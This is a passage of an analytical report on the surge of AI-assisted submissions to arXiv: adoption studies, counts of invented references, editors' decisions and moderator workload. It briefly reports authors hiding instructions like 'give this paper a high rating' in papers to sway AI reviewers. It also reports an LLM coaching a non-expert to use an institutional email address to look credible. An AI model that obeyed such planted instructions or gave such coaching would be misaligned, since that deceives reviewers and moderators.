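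The study does not claim to show that LLMs caused the extra output. People who take up a new tool early may already be on the way to writing more. The date of adoption also depends on when someone posts a paper that crosses the threshold. Someone in a productive spell posts more papers and has more chances to cross it, so measured adoption will tend to coincide with busy periods even if the LLM has no effect on output. The method also can't identify which co-author used the LLM if only one of five did.

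Even at face value, a 36% increase is too small to explain the surge. If no arXiv author had used LLMs in September 2024 and all had since adopted them with that effect, monthly submissions would have risen from 20,569 to about 28,000, but they reached 40,363. Many authors were already using LLMs by 2024, so later adoption would have added even less. However, the study covered LLMs from 2023 and early 2024, which mostly helped with prose. Agents that can write code, run analyses and find proofs may well have a larger effect. The estimate also leaves out people who would never have written a paper without AI, since they have no earlier output to compare.

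Nee and colleagues use newer data and compare fields instead of authors. They built a "synthetic" mathematics from a weighted blend of monthly listings in 18 other arXiv fields, choosing the weights so that the blend followed the real mathematics listings from 2018 to 2025. The two differed by no more than 2% in each year from 2022 to 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics had 47,127 listings, 11.9% more than the 42,113 the blend predicted. Other reasonable choices of fields and starting years gave gaps of 9.6% to 14.9%. When they repeated the exercise for other fields, none of the 14 that the method could fit well enough showed as strong a break.

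The 11.9% gap measures only what happened in mathematics beyond the changes in the blend. Physicists and computer scientists also use AI, so the blend already includes any effect of AI on their output, and the gap is not the share of mathematics due to AI. The timing does suggest that AI played a part, because mathematics showed no unusual growth in the three years after ChatGPT came out but diverged from the blend in the year when AI systems became good at proofs.

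Comparing a field's submissions with its own past would include the effect common to all fields, but the result depends on the assumed trend, as it does for arXiv's total. Nee and colleagues estimated that mathematics submissions were 36.8% above their earlier trend when they fitted the trend from 2018, and 62.1% above when they fitted it from 2020.

### Other causes

Researchers worldwide were already publishing more before ChatGPT. Nee and colleagues cite figures of about 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, or growth of 6.6% a year. arXiv's old trend already includes growth of that kind, and the recent jump is far steeper. arXiv received about 26,000 submissions in September 2025, so the total rose by about 26% in the first year of the surge and 55% in the second, much faster than the number of scientists grows.

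The growth of AI as a research field might explain some of the rise. Submissions to ICLR, an AI conference, grew about 20% a year from 2,213 for 2020 to 3,792 for 2023, whose deadline fell shortly before ChatGPT's release. They then grew 74% a year, to 19,814 for 2026. The field has attracted much more money and many more students, but its researchers are also among the heaviest users of LLMs, and the ICLR totals don't separate the two effects.

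The effect of AI tools is easier to isolate in fields that have little to do with AI. Nee and colleagues found that mathematics listings rose by 33.5% from January–August 2025 to the same months of 2026, with increases in 29 of the field's 30 categories. Such broad growth is hard to attribute to interest in machine learning, although the listings include papers cross-listed from other fields. Listings grew by 31% in mathematical physics and 20% in theoretical high-energy physics, but only 2.6% in experimental nuclear physics. LLMs can help theorists finish calculations, but experimentalists still have to wait for accelerator time. A general increase in the number of physicists would not obviously explain why theory grew so much faster.

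Conference deadlines mostly move papers from one month to another. Many authors post to arXiv when they submit to a conference, and ICLR's deadline usually falls around the end of September, so a change of a few days can shift papers into or out of September's count. But submissions were higher still in October 2026, which a shift between the two months can't explain. Deadlines can raise the annual total only if authors write extra papers to meet them.

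AI is the most likely main cause of the acceleration in submissions since 2025, given the acceleration's timing and its concentration in theoretical work. The number of additional papers due to AI is still very uncertain, and nobody has measured it for arXiv as a whole.

### Newcomers or prolific authors?

arXiv's own people have given different accounts of who is behind the surge. In October 2025 Ginsparg told Singh (2025), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, that it came primarily from new submitters. Long-time contributors, he said, were not "going to the dark side". A year later Boboris justified the cap by a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, across open-access repositories generally. The totals that follow in the post don't show this, because 40,000 papers could come from many authors or few.

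The study of mathematics papers offers a partial answer. Nee and colleagues counted how many papers each author posted from January to August. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of authors with at least five papers rose by 81.6%, and the number with at least ten rose by 170.1%. Authors with at least five papers went from 2.45% to 3.80% of all active authors, and those with at least ten went from 0.21% to 0.49%.

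These figures imply that the number of active authors grew by about 17%, because the shares rose more slowly than the counts. The researchers identified authors by name, so they may have merged some who share one. Total listings rose by 33.5%, so the increase in authors explains roughly half of the growth. The rest comes from authors posting more papers each and working in smaller teams, with single-author papers up by 54.7%. Both accounts are therefore partly right for mathematics.

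The earlier evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from established authors either. Kusumegi and colleagues found their 36% increase among people who already had a record of papers before adopting AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that the mixture estimates to September 2024 were also higher for papers whose first authors posted preprints more often.

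Ginsparg was looking at different data, however. He had noticed arXiv's rejection rate climbing since 2023, and rejected papers probably don't appear in the public listings that Nee and colleagues used. If newcomers' papers are rejected more often, newcomers will make up a larger share of submissions than of posted papers. Their share may also have changed in 2026, because arXiv's new endorsement rule made it harder for first-time submitters to post but didn't slow down existing users with AI agents.

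## Judging how much of it is low quality

arXiv gave no count of the thin, salami-sliced and dense AI-written papers that it complained about when it announced the cap. Gault quotes only its statement that "many" of the new submissions fell short of its requirements. The complaint is a judgement by people who see the submissions every day, and outsiders can't check it directly.

One way to test it would be to have specialists grade 400 random papers from September 2024 and 400 from September 2026, with the dates hidden. The share of poor papers in each sample would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. But grading 800 papers takes a lot of specialists' time, which arXiv is short of. Researchers have mostly counted things a computer can find, such as invented references and AI-written text.

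### Thin, sliced and dense papers

A thin paper contains too little that is new, for example because it runs a known method on one more dataset. A reader can recognise one by setting aside the introduction and everything already in the papers it cites, then looking at what remains. Length is a poor guide, since a counterexample to a well-known conjecture may fit on one page. Even so, *Policies for specific content types* lists "very short work" among the things arXiv typically does not accept.

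A moderator can't recognise a salami paper, which reports one slice of a larger study, without seeing the other slices. The signs are overlapping authors, shared data, and conclusions that make most sense when read together. Software easily finds repeated text, but an LLM can reword a methods section in seconds, so shared data are a better clue than shared wording.

The dense AI-written paper is the hardest of the three to define. "Dense" presumably means packed with technical terms and results, with little indication of which matter. But careful researchers can produce such papers too. Gureckis Lab's *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (2026) describes work that people did themselves and then polished with AI well beyond what used to be normal in science. Authors once hesitated to add another table because it took time and effort. Now it takes a few seconds, so they add it. To tell over-polished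 research from empty text, a reader has to find the main claim and check whether the analyses support it.

### Counting invented references

Invented references are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Ginsparg was again one of the researchers.

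Their program searched for the title of each reference in two large indexes of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were not academic works, or the program had misread their titles. The researchers used a small LLM to discard the non-academic items and extract the titles again, which left 1.54% without a match. They then searched Google Scholar for those, and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of it or several other papers had cited the same title.

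Some references had always failed to match, because of formatting errors or gaps in the indexes, and the rate was fairly stable until late 2022. The estimate of invented references is the increase over that baseline. If 1.0% of references failed to match before LLMs and 1.4% fail now, for instance, the estimate is 0.4%. The method doesn't identify which of the unmatched references are invented.

| Collection | Papers checked | Estimated invented references, August 2025 | Share of references |
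|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 3,353 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 478 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 767 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 8,140 | 0.27% |

The monthly figures add up to 12,738. Zhao and colleagues assumed the trends would continue to December and arrived at 146,932 for all of 2025, so the study's best-known number is partly a projection.

The figure of nearly 150,000 invented references is mostly not about preprints, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) attributed them all to four preprint servers. One of the four, PubMed Central, is an archive of biomedical journal articles, which the study included to see whether the problem extended to peer-reviewed work. It accounts for 64% of the August total (the researchers presumably scaled up the count from their sample). arXiv accounts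 for 26%, which would be about 39,000 references over the year if the proportions held.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some references, but no more than 10%, had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. A handful of wholly fabricated papers therefore can't explain the increase. This is consistent with Dietterich's statement that a small proportion of authors send many of the poor papers, because one author may send several papers with one bad reference each.

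The rates were highest in computer science and the social sciences, and higher for single authors and small teams than for large ones. Researchers whose papers had invented references also tended to have published less. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had 62% fewer pre-2023 publications than those on comparable papers. By 2025 that gap in output had closed.

Subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing also tended to have more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, so estimated LLM use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields (0.44² ≈ 0.19). This is evidence that LLMs contribute to invented references, but writing style alone is a weak predictor of which subfields have them.

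The method can miss invented references. It checks titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference that attributed a real paper's title and venue to prominent scholars who had nothing to do with it. An invented title can also pass if enough papers have copied it for Google Scholar to list it. In fields where references usually omit titles, the program has little to search for.

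Other errors push the estimate up. A real work from an obscure outlet, or one with a title full of mathematics, may fail to match. Subtracting the baseline removes such errors only if they stay equally common. If authors now cite more new or obscure works that the indexes don't yet include, the estimate counts some of those as invented. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a check by hand reduced 464 suspicious references to 30 confirmed as invented, in 14 papers. The check was deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be invented.

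### Two audits of biomedical papers

In a separate audit of the biomedical literature, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues looked for references whose titles matched no existing publication (*Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, 2026). They found such references in one paper in 2,828 from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

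Both studies used PubMed Central and found the steepest rise in fabricated references from mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 in papers from January 2023 to February 2026, as Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for August 2025 alone.

The gap remains when fabricated references are counted per paper. The *Lancet* audit implies about 0.3 per hundred papers in 2025, if affected papers had the audit's overall average of 1.4 each. Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references per paper. At their rate of 0.27%, that is about 14 fabricated references per hundred papers, more than forty times as many.

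Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Topaz and colleagues judged individual references, and used AI to separate fabrications from formatting discrepancies such as shortened titles. They may have missed many fabrications that were hard to confirm. Zhao and colleagues' excess includes anything that has begun to fail the matching process more often, for whatever reason. The true number may well lie between the two estimates, and the evidence that it has risen is much stronger than the evidence for how high it is.

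Both audits also show that peer review doesn't reliably catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. In computer science, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

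### What an invented reference proves

An invented reference shows that the authors did not check it. When Dietterich announced arXiv's ban for unchecked AI text in May 2026, he went further, arguing that if authors leave clear evidence that they didn't check an LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

An invented reference is a good reason for a busy moderator to stop reading. But a proof can be correct even if the introduction cites a paper that doesn't exist. Most affected papers contain only a few such references, which suggests that many authors were careless about part of their work. A moderator also can't tell from the reference alone how it got there. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

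There is some evidence that papers with invented references tend to have other faults. Zhao and colleagues found invented references 4.5 times as often in 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected as in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other reasons. Still, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

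The absence of invented references is only weak evidence that a paper is careful. Suppose 20 of every 100 papers are careless, one in ten careless papers contains an invented reference, and no careful paper does. A perfect checker would flag two of the 100 papers. Of the 98 that pass, 18 are careless, so passing the check lowers the chance that a paper is careless only from 20% to 18.4%.

The check may also become less useful as LLMs improve. In experiments between 2023 and 2025, LLMs invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they supplied. A tool that looks up each paper before citing it should invent fewer, so a careless author who used one would pass the check. However, the total number of invented references was still rising in 2025, despite better tools. Zhao and colleagues think authors cite real papers for claims those papers don't make more often than they invent references, and this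 is much harder to detect.

Some bad papers even depend on real references. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that people increasingly post preprints to raise citation counts, which works only if the papers they cite exist. Reference checkers also can't tell whether an experiment took place. 闻乐 recounts how Raphael Wimmer, a researcher in human–computer interaction, used the AI writing tool Prism to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never done.

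### What journal editors made of AI-written submissions

Editors' decisions measure quality more directly, because editors consider what a paper contributes. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (May 2026) reported that submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* had risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and that the writing had become worse. The 42% figure comes from *More Versus Better*, by the journal's AI task force (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026).

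They compared submissions from January 2022 to November 2023 with those from January 2024 to November 2025. They call the first period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT was available for the last 12 of its 23 months. The 42% figure might be different if the first period had ended before ChatGPT's release.

"Worse" writing here mainly means writing that is harder to read. Abstracts submitted in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than those from January 2021 on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that penalises long sentences and words. Abstracts with more AI text had more jargon, but also less hedging and more specific detail. This fits arXiv's complaint about dense papers, although a good paper can still have an abstract that is hard to read.

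Gartenberg and colleagues scored the abstracts with Pangram and followed the editors' decisions. The table covers first submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The researchers doubt that editors recognised the AI text, so the papers with the most of it were probably weaker in other ways. Papers with light AI use did at least as well as those with almost none. But the amount of AI text would make a poor filter. Editors rejected 2,240 of these papers without review, and more than half of them (1,204) were in the lowest AI group. Turning away every paper that scored over 70% would have spared the editors only 329 of those rejections, and would also have excluded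 15 papers that they thought worth revising.

The AI text may not be why the papers were weak, either. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the association between AI use and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps editors would have rejected the heaviest users' papers anyway. But the comparison could have missed a modest effect, because few authors may have submitted enough papers.

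The percentages don't apply to arXiv, which has much lower standards for accepting papers than a selective management journal. A paper that the journal rejects for adding little to theory may still be a good preprint.

### The dispute over small papers

People disagree about how low that bar should be. Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that preprints are for small and unfinished work, and that the paper is an arbitrary unit inherited from print journals. A single figure with its data, a negative result or an analysis that led nowhere may help another laboratory months or years before a polished paper would have appeared. In Avasthi's view, authors should decide when such work is ready to share, especially if no journal would publish it.

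arXiv wants more than that. Its guidance on the cap asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", and its standards, in Avasthi's summary, require each submission to stand on its own as novel and significant research. Avasthi replies that judging completeness and significance is what journals do.

People at arXiv have sometimes described its role differently. A moderator for its computational linguistics category wrote in *moderating principles* (2022) that a preprint repository exists for "open distribution, not vetting", apart from checking that a paper is scholarly and in the right category. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, has a standard somewhere between the moderator's and arXiv's. Its *Moderation Policy* asks that papers be "minimally informative".

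An invented example shows where Avasthi and arXiv differ. A research group claims that a training trick raises a model's accuracy by 2 percentage points. A student repeats the experiment, finds a gain of 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.5, and reports it in a four-page paper. Avasthi would want the paper posted, and it should pass arXiv's test too, because it is complete and gives good evidence against the claimed gain. If the interval had run from −3.0 to 3.2, the experiment would have shown almost nothing about whether the trick works. arXiv could fairly call that paper thin, while Avasthi might still want the data shared so that others could add to them. A moderator who judged by length, or by the lack of a positive result, would treat the two versions alike.

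A thirty-page paper proposing a "unified framework" for trust in AI agents might have fluent prose, eleven diagrams and sixty real references, but never make a claim that could turn out to be false. It would still fail arXiv's standard of significance, and Avasthi, who has no sympathy for papers without substance, wouldn't defend it either. Avasthi expects machines to detect such papers by checking for the raw data, code and version histories that real work leaves behind. That may work for experiments, but good conceptual papers often have no data to attach, so somebody who knows the field will probably have to read this one.

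AI can also produce correct proofs that add little. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, a newsletter on AI in science, mentions a warning that the next mathematics paper mills will produce correct proofs instead of fraudulent ones. If an AI agent proves an inequality that specialists wanted, and the author has checked the proof and disclosed the AI's role, both sides should welcome the paper. But the same agent might prove 500 new and correct variations that nobody asked about. Avasthi's argument for sharing any real result seems to allow a separate paper for each. arXiv's position is stronger here, since one paper with a table of 500 results would serve readers just as well and take far less of a moderator's time.

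The last example is a survey of 2,000 programmers about AI tools, which was split into four papers, each using a different measure of productivity. If the paper is an arbitrary unit, four small papers with real data are fine. Each may stand on its own, so arXiv's test might not catch them. They do harm when readers mistake them for four independent studies. Averaging four equally precise, independent results halves the standard error, but these results all depend on the same 2,000 people, and an unusual sample would distort all four. Naming the other three papers in each one would prevent the mistake, though authors who split a study to lengthen their publication lists have little reason to do so.

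## Screening a submission and where the work piles up

Someone who knows the field has to read a fluent paper to find out whether it has any substance. arXiv's moderators decide most cases from the title and abstract and rarely read a whole paper, which is how arXiv can announce most submissions within a day.

### From upload to announcement

An author logs in, uploads the paper, chooses a main category and any secondary ones, and submits. Someone new to arXiv needs an endorsement before submitting. Authors generally send LaTeX source files, and arXiv's software builds the finished paper from them, adds a watermark and passes it to the moderators, as Dietterich, a moderator, explained to AIhub (2020).

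The author can follow the paper's progress through a few labels, which arXiv explains on the help page *Submission Status*. The paper is "processing" while the software analyses it, and the author can't edit it during that time. It then becomes either "submitted", meaning it is queued for announcement, or "on hold".

Some holds are for technical faults. *Why is my submission on Hold?*, another help page, suggests checking for references that don't display properly, leftover line numbers, and PDFs whose text a computer can't read. Staff write to the author if something needs fixing.

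Other holds concern the content. arXiv already had automated plagiarism detection in 2020, and in 2023 its staff introduced tools that catch overlapping text and "concerning words", according to the *Annual Report 2023*. By July 2026 it was also using an algorithm to pick out suspected AI-generated papers, CERN Courier reported. When one of these tools flags a paper, arXiv puts it on hold and a person decides what to do with it.

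Moderators can also place holds. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that when an established author's earlier papers went through without problems, the next one usually passes unless something raises a concern. Moderators check newcomers' papers more carefully. Still, for most papers they only need to glance at the title and abstract, and they often know the authors already. A smaller fraction needs follow-up because the paper may be "completely deranged rubbish", belong in another category, fall outside arXiv's scope, or contain something odd that needs checking.

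An author whose paper is on hold for moderation can do little except wait, and deleting and resubmitting it only lengthens the delay. The moderators may release the paper as it is, move it to another category, or decline it. They can decline it for careless preparation, lack of originality or significance, plagiarised or falsified content, or being a course project or research proposal rather than finished research. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv often gets students' homework, and occasionally a paper on cold fusion or a claimed solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Authors whose earlier papers moderators have delayed or declined can expect more scrutiny next time.

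An author who disagrees can appeal through arXiv's support portal. *Appealing a moderation decision* explains that the author has to describe the research in detail, say why the moderators should reconsider, and attach the paper. Appellate moderators review appeals alongside their ordinary jobs. They settle most appeals within two weeks, and arXiv asks authors to wait four weeks before enquiring. The decision is final and comes without detailed feedback. Omitting it saves moderators a great deal of time, but a careful author may never learn whether they could have fixed the problem.

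Five days a week, arXiv normally announces papers at 8 p.m. New York time if it has received and accepted them by 2 p.m. Readers can still complain about a paper after that, but arXiv is reluctant to act on problems it missed, which makes the check before announcement more important. Morrisett told Jones that staff had searched posted papers for hidden instructions such as "give this paper a high rating", which authors insert to influence AI reviewers, and found them in a handful. arXiv left those papers up because it doesn't want to act as a judge.

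### Why a quick look used to be enough

Ginsparg calls arXiv's filter "career review" rather than peer review. In an interview with Singh, he said an experienced moderator could use "the one look approximation to peer review", a quick scan for signs that the author didn't know the field. A paper claiming that Einstein was wrong, for example, would fail if its author seemed unaware of why physicists think otherwise, or of earlier work that had dealt with the same objection. The moderator didn't have to find the mistake in the equations.

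Moderators could look over a submission quickly because they already knew the subfield, including who worked in it and what those people were arguing about. They also relied on the effort that a convincing paper used to take. Somebody who could write twenty pages in the style of a string theorist, with the right references, had usually spent years learning string theory. The style was therefore fairly good evidence of training, though it didn't show that the paper was right.

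LLMs have weakened that evidence. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and individual paragraphs of a machine-written paper can look reasonable, but a reader who follows the argument finds "gigantic missing" steps. A grand claim in the introduction may never come up again, even in the conclusion. Moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day can't find these faults by skimming. Ginsparg also suspects that reviewers unconsciously treat good prose as a sign of good work, and that LLMs could reverse this signal.

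Morrisett told Jones that, to a first approximation, arXiv is likely to accept anything that "looks and smells like a scientific paper". This standard is vulnerable because, he says, anyone can now get a plausible paper from Claude or ChatGPT. He mentions an earlier source of fakes, MathGen, which generates nonsense mathematics papers without AI, but those were easy to spot.

Ginsparg became alarmed while hiking with his son in the Adirondacks. He had been telling his son about the rise in rejections, and his son wondered how people outside research knew about arXiv. His son then asked an LLM on his phone how to publicise "my new theory of the universe". It produced a journal-style abstract, a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and step-by-step instructions for submitting to arXiv. When his son asked whether his lack of expertise in the field mattered, the LLM's answer was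 to register with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated an affiliation as a mark of credibility. The exchange took less than five minutes, and his son supplied no technical content.

The test shows how little effort it takes to produce something in the form of a paper. A moderator might still have rejected this one, which was never submitted, because a new theory of the universe from an unknown author is just the sort of paper that moderators check more closely. The advice about email addresses is out of date now that newcomers need a personal endorsement. But the test helps explain why people with no connection to research had started sending papers to arXiv.

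Many of these people mean no harm. Ginsparg pointed Singh to a news story about a man who, encouraged by a chatbot, believed for three weeks that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Others want to pad their CVs, or belong to groups that cite one another to inflate their citation counts. Moderators can't easily tell an author's motive from the text, and it makes little difference to how long a paper takes to check.

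Ginsparg has been building prototype filters that check for more than polished writing. He has tried measuring how dense the text is and analysing patterns in stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). He has also looked for bullet-point structures that resemble presentation slides, and for traces of machine translation that can reveal a pasted paragraph. The filters are meant to pick out papers that a person should read more closely, not to prove that AI wrote a paper or to reject anything.

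Even a good filter of this kind creates work for moderators. Suppose arXiv gets 40,000 papers in a month and should reject 2,000 of them. A filter that flags 80% of the bad papers and 5% of the good ones will give moderators 3,500 papers to examine, of which 1,600 are bad and 1,900 are good. If more good authors then start polishing their text with LLMs, and the filter flags 10% of the good papers as a result, the total rises by more than half to 5,400, but still includes only 1,600 bad papers.

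Something like this may already be happening. In July 2026 CERN Courier reported that arXiv's rejection rates had climbed, but that the number of papers on hold had climbed faster. Sigurðsson said that the held papers put "a major strain" on staff and moderators. He added that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but that testing and deploying them is difficult when they soon become outdated, because AI models change and authors react to whatever arXiv does.

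### How many papers arXiv rejects

Rejection rates were low and stable until 2023 and have risen sharply since, according to Ginsparg's data. A rough estimate of their size is possible from the study of invented references by Zhao and colleagues. They found invented references 4.5 times as often in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones, yet 21.2% of all the invented references were in the rejected ones. If r is the rejected share of manuscripts, and both groups have similar numbers of references per paper, then

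4.5r / (4.5r + 1 − r) = 0.212

which gives r = 0.056, or about 6%. This is only an average for the manuscripts in the study, and the rate by late 2026 could be quite different.

The rejection rate also depends on who gets as far as submitting. Morrisett told Jones in May 2026 that the new endorsement rule seemed to have reduced the number of papers arXiv was rejecting. This needn't conflict with CERN Courier's report two months later, which may have been comparing 2026 with a much earlier period. A newcomer who can't get an endorsement never submits, so their paper doesn't count as a rejection. A lower rejection rate could therefore mean that arXiv is turning people away earlier rather than that the papers people want to post have improved.

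### The load on moderators and staff

The *Annual Report 2023* gives the numbers of moderators and support tickets for 2023. For September 2026, Boboris gives the numbers of submissions and tickets, and Cutts puts the number of moderators at about 300. The ratios in the table are calculated from these figures.

| | 2023, monthly average | October 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 17,374 | 20,710 | 40,363 |
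| Moderators | 205 | 205 | about 300 |
| Submissions per moderator | 85 | 101 | 135 |
| Support tickets | 2,500 | over 3,000 | almost 9,000 |
| Tickets per 100 submissions | 14 | about 15 | 22 |

October 2023 is the fairer comparison, since both it and September 2026 were record months. Between the two, submissions per moderator rose by about a third and tickets roughly tripled. (The two sources may not count tickets in quite the same way. The report for 2023 calls them user support tickets, while Boboris includes tickets for moderators.)

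At the 2023 average of 14.4 tickets per hundred submissions, September 2026 would have had about 5,800 tickets. Growth in submissions therefore explains roughly half of the increase from 2,500 to almost 9,000, and the other half comes from more tickets per submission. The staff has grown much more slowly, from 21 people in 2023 to 27 in May 2026, and many of them are programmers or managers. In 2023, the editorial and support team consisted of the scientific director, five staff members and several part-time students.

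The moderators' load looks light by comparison. September 2026 had 22 weekdays, so 135 papers a month is about six a day, fewer than the ten to fifteen abstracts that Ginsparg says moderators used to skim. At a minute each, six papers take six minutes. If one paper in ten now needs twenty minutes of reading, the daily average rises to about seventeen minutes, even with no extra submissions. A rise in the share of papers that moderators have to read can matter more than a rise in the number submitted.

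arXiv also can't spread papers evenly among moderators, as the average assumes, because a specialist in galaxies can't moderate machine learning. With about 300 moderators and more than 150 categories, there are only about two moderators per category. In an invented example, two categories have three moderators each. One gets 60 papers a month and the other 300, or 20 and 100 per moderator. If submissions to the busier category increase sixfold, as they have in cs.AI, its moderators have 600 papers each, while those in the other category still have 20. The average is then 310 papers per moderator, which is far from either group's load.

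arXiv does recruit for the busier categories, so the real differences are probably smaller. But the problem was there before the surge. The *Annual Report 2023* states that many categories needed more moderators, and that high numbers of papers per moderator made holds both more common and longer.

Holds can lengthen quite suddenly. A volunteer who has time to settle 20 held papers a week can keep up with 18 new ones. If 22 arrive every week, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 52 papers after six months, which is more than two and a half weeks' work. That increase of less than a quarter is enough to turn a short wait into one of several weeks in that category, even if papers in other categories are still announced the next morning.

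### How long papers wait

arXiv's two help pages on holds describe the wait differently. *Why is my submission on Hold?* says arXiv usually resolves most holds within 48 hours, while *Submission Status* says the process may take several days because of the large number of submissions. In the October statement that Gault quoted, Dietterich said good papers could wait days or weeks. Dietterich is well placed to know, but the statement doesn't give the number of papers that wait that long, and arXiv had just introduced a cap that it needed to justify.

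In July 2026 an author whose own preprint was on hold tried to measure the delays. arXiv's paper pages show when each paper was submitted but not when it was announced, so the author took announcement dates from old copies of arXiv's listing pages in the Internet Archive, at three-month intervals back to January 2015. For the latest 90 days, arXiv's listings were still available. The author counted the working days between submission and announcement for a final sample of 63,847 papers.

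The overall delay has not increased recently, nor has there been a sustained increase at any time since 2015. In most categories the median was one working day, the ordinary overnight wait, but a few papers waited much longer. The table shows delays in working days for some of the categories.

| Category | Papers | Median delay | Mean delay | Nine in ten announced within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum physics (quant-ph) | 4,119 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
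| Theoretical high-energy physics (hep-th) | 3,067 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 803 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 7,290 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Computers and society (cs.CY) | 1,764 | 2 | 6.0 | 21 |
| General mathematics (math.GM) | 35 | 4 | 6.8 | 13 |

The author's paper turned out to belong in cs.CY, one of the slowest categories. Delays there may be long because many papers, like this one, start in the wrong category and a moderator has to move them. General mathematics has a similarly long delay, but its figures are very rough because they cover only 35 papers.

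These results are compatible with Dietterich's statement. In cs.AI, at least half of the papers waited no more than one day, and nine in ten waited no more than two. Those papers can contribute at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 days to the mean. The mean is 2.02, so the slowest tenth must account for at least 0.72 days of it. Those papers therefore waited at least 7.2 working days on average, well over a week, although most authors in cs.AI noticed nothing unusual.

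Complaints can increase even if the share of papers held up in screening stays the same. If one paper in twenty is held up, that would have been about 1,000 papers in September 2024 and about 2,000 in September 2026.

The analysis could have missed a recent slowdown. It ends in early July 2026, before the record months of September and October. It includes only papers that arXiv had announced, so it leaves out those still on hold. Samples taken every three months can also miss a slow fortnight between them. The category figures combine papers from different years, so they can't show whether cs.CY has become slower. The analysis is good evidence that the typical wait hadn't changed by the summer of 2026, but weak evidence about the longest waits in the autumn.

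### Did arXiv collapse?

Cutts and Ginsparg shared the alarm expressed by the blogger telescoper and in the headline on Gault's article, though none of the four said that arXiv had collapsed. Cutts wrote of a "slopocalypse" and overwhelmed moderators, and Ginsparg told Singh that LLMs were "an existential threat to the entire enterprise".

arXiv kept taking and announcing papers throughout the autumn, even in the record month of October. The typical wait was still one working day in July, the last month with available data, so there was no sign then of a backlog that delayed nearly everyone. The handling of held papers did slow down, and the handling of support requests probably did too, though no response times for those are public. "Strained", which is close to the word Sigurðsson used, would therefore describe arXiv better than "collapsed".

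Cutts notes that OSF Preprints, the Center for Open Science's preprint server for all fields, paused new submissions indefinitely in August 2025. arXiv is much larger and has more moderators, but the pause shows that a preprint server can stop taking papers.

Ginsparg's warning is about trust more than speed. arXiv could announce every paper on time and still become much less useful if readers found so many empty papers in the daily listing that they stopped looking at it. Delay figures wouldn't measure that loss, and they might even improve if moderators stopped reading closely and let more papers through.

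arXiv's old software has been a separate source of strain. Its technical director wrote in the *Annual Report 2023* that arXiv had reached the limits of its legacy system, and Morrisett called the software "creaky" in May 2026. arXiv proposed a replacement, arXiv-CE (for "Cloud Edition"), in 2022 and began work in earnest the following year. By the end of 2023 it was serving all browsing and downloads from the cloud, but the database and the remaining services stayed on Cornell's machines. On 17 October 2026 Boboris (2026) announced that the project was close to completion.

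Boboris (2026), in *Scheduled Database Maintenance*, warned users a week ahead that a database move on 28 October would disrupt service. arXiv planned to close submission and moderation for five hours and skip that evening's announcement, while still letting people read and search papers. Anyone who found the submission page closed that morning was therefore seeing planned maintenance, not a failure under load.

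Once arXiv has migrated its other services as well as the database, it will be able to add computing capacity without buying hardware, and its engineers should spend less time maintaining old machines. Moderators may also benefit from arXiv Check, a moderation portal that staff were developing in 2023. It lets them place and release holds, see which papers a colleague has already looked at, and lock a paper so that two people don't overwrite each other's decisions. This avoids duplicated work, but a moderator still has to read the paper when the abstract isn't enough.

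## Restricting entry and punishing unchecked AI text

Between October 2025 and May 2026, arXiv introduced four rules meant to reduce its moderators' work. Three set conditions for submitting a paper, and under the fourth, arXiv suspends authors whose papers contain unchecked AI text.

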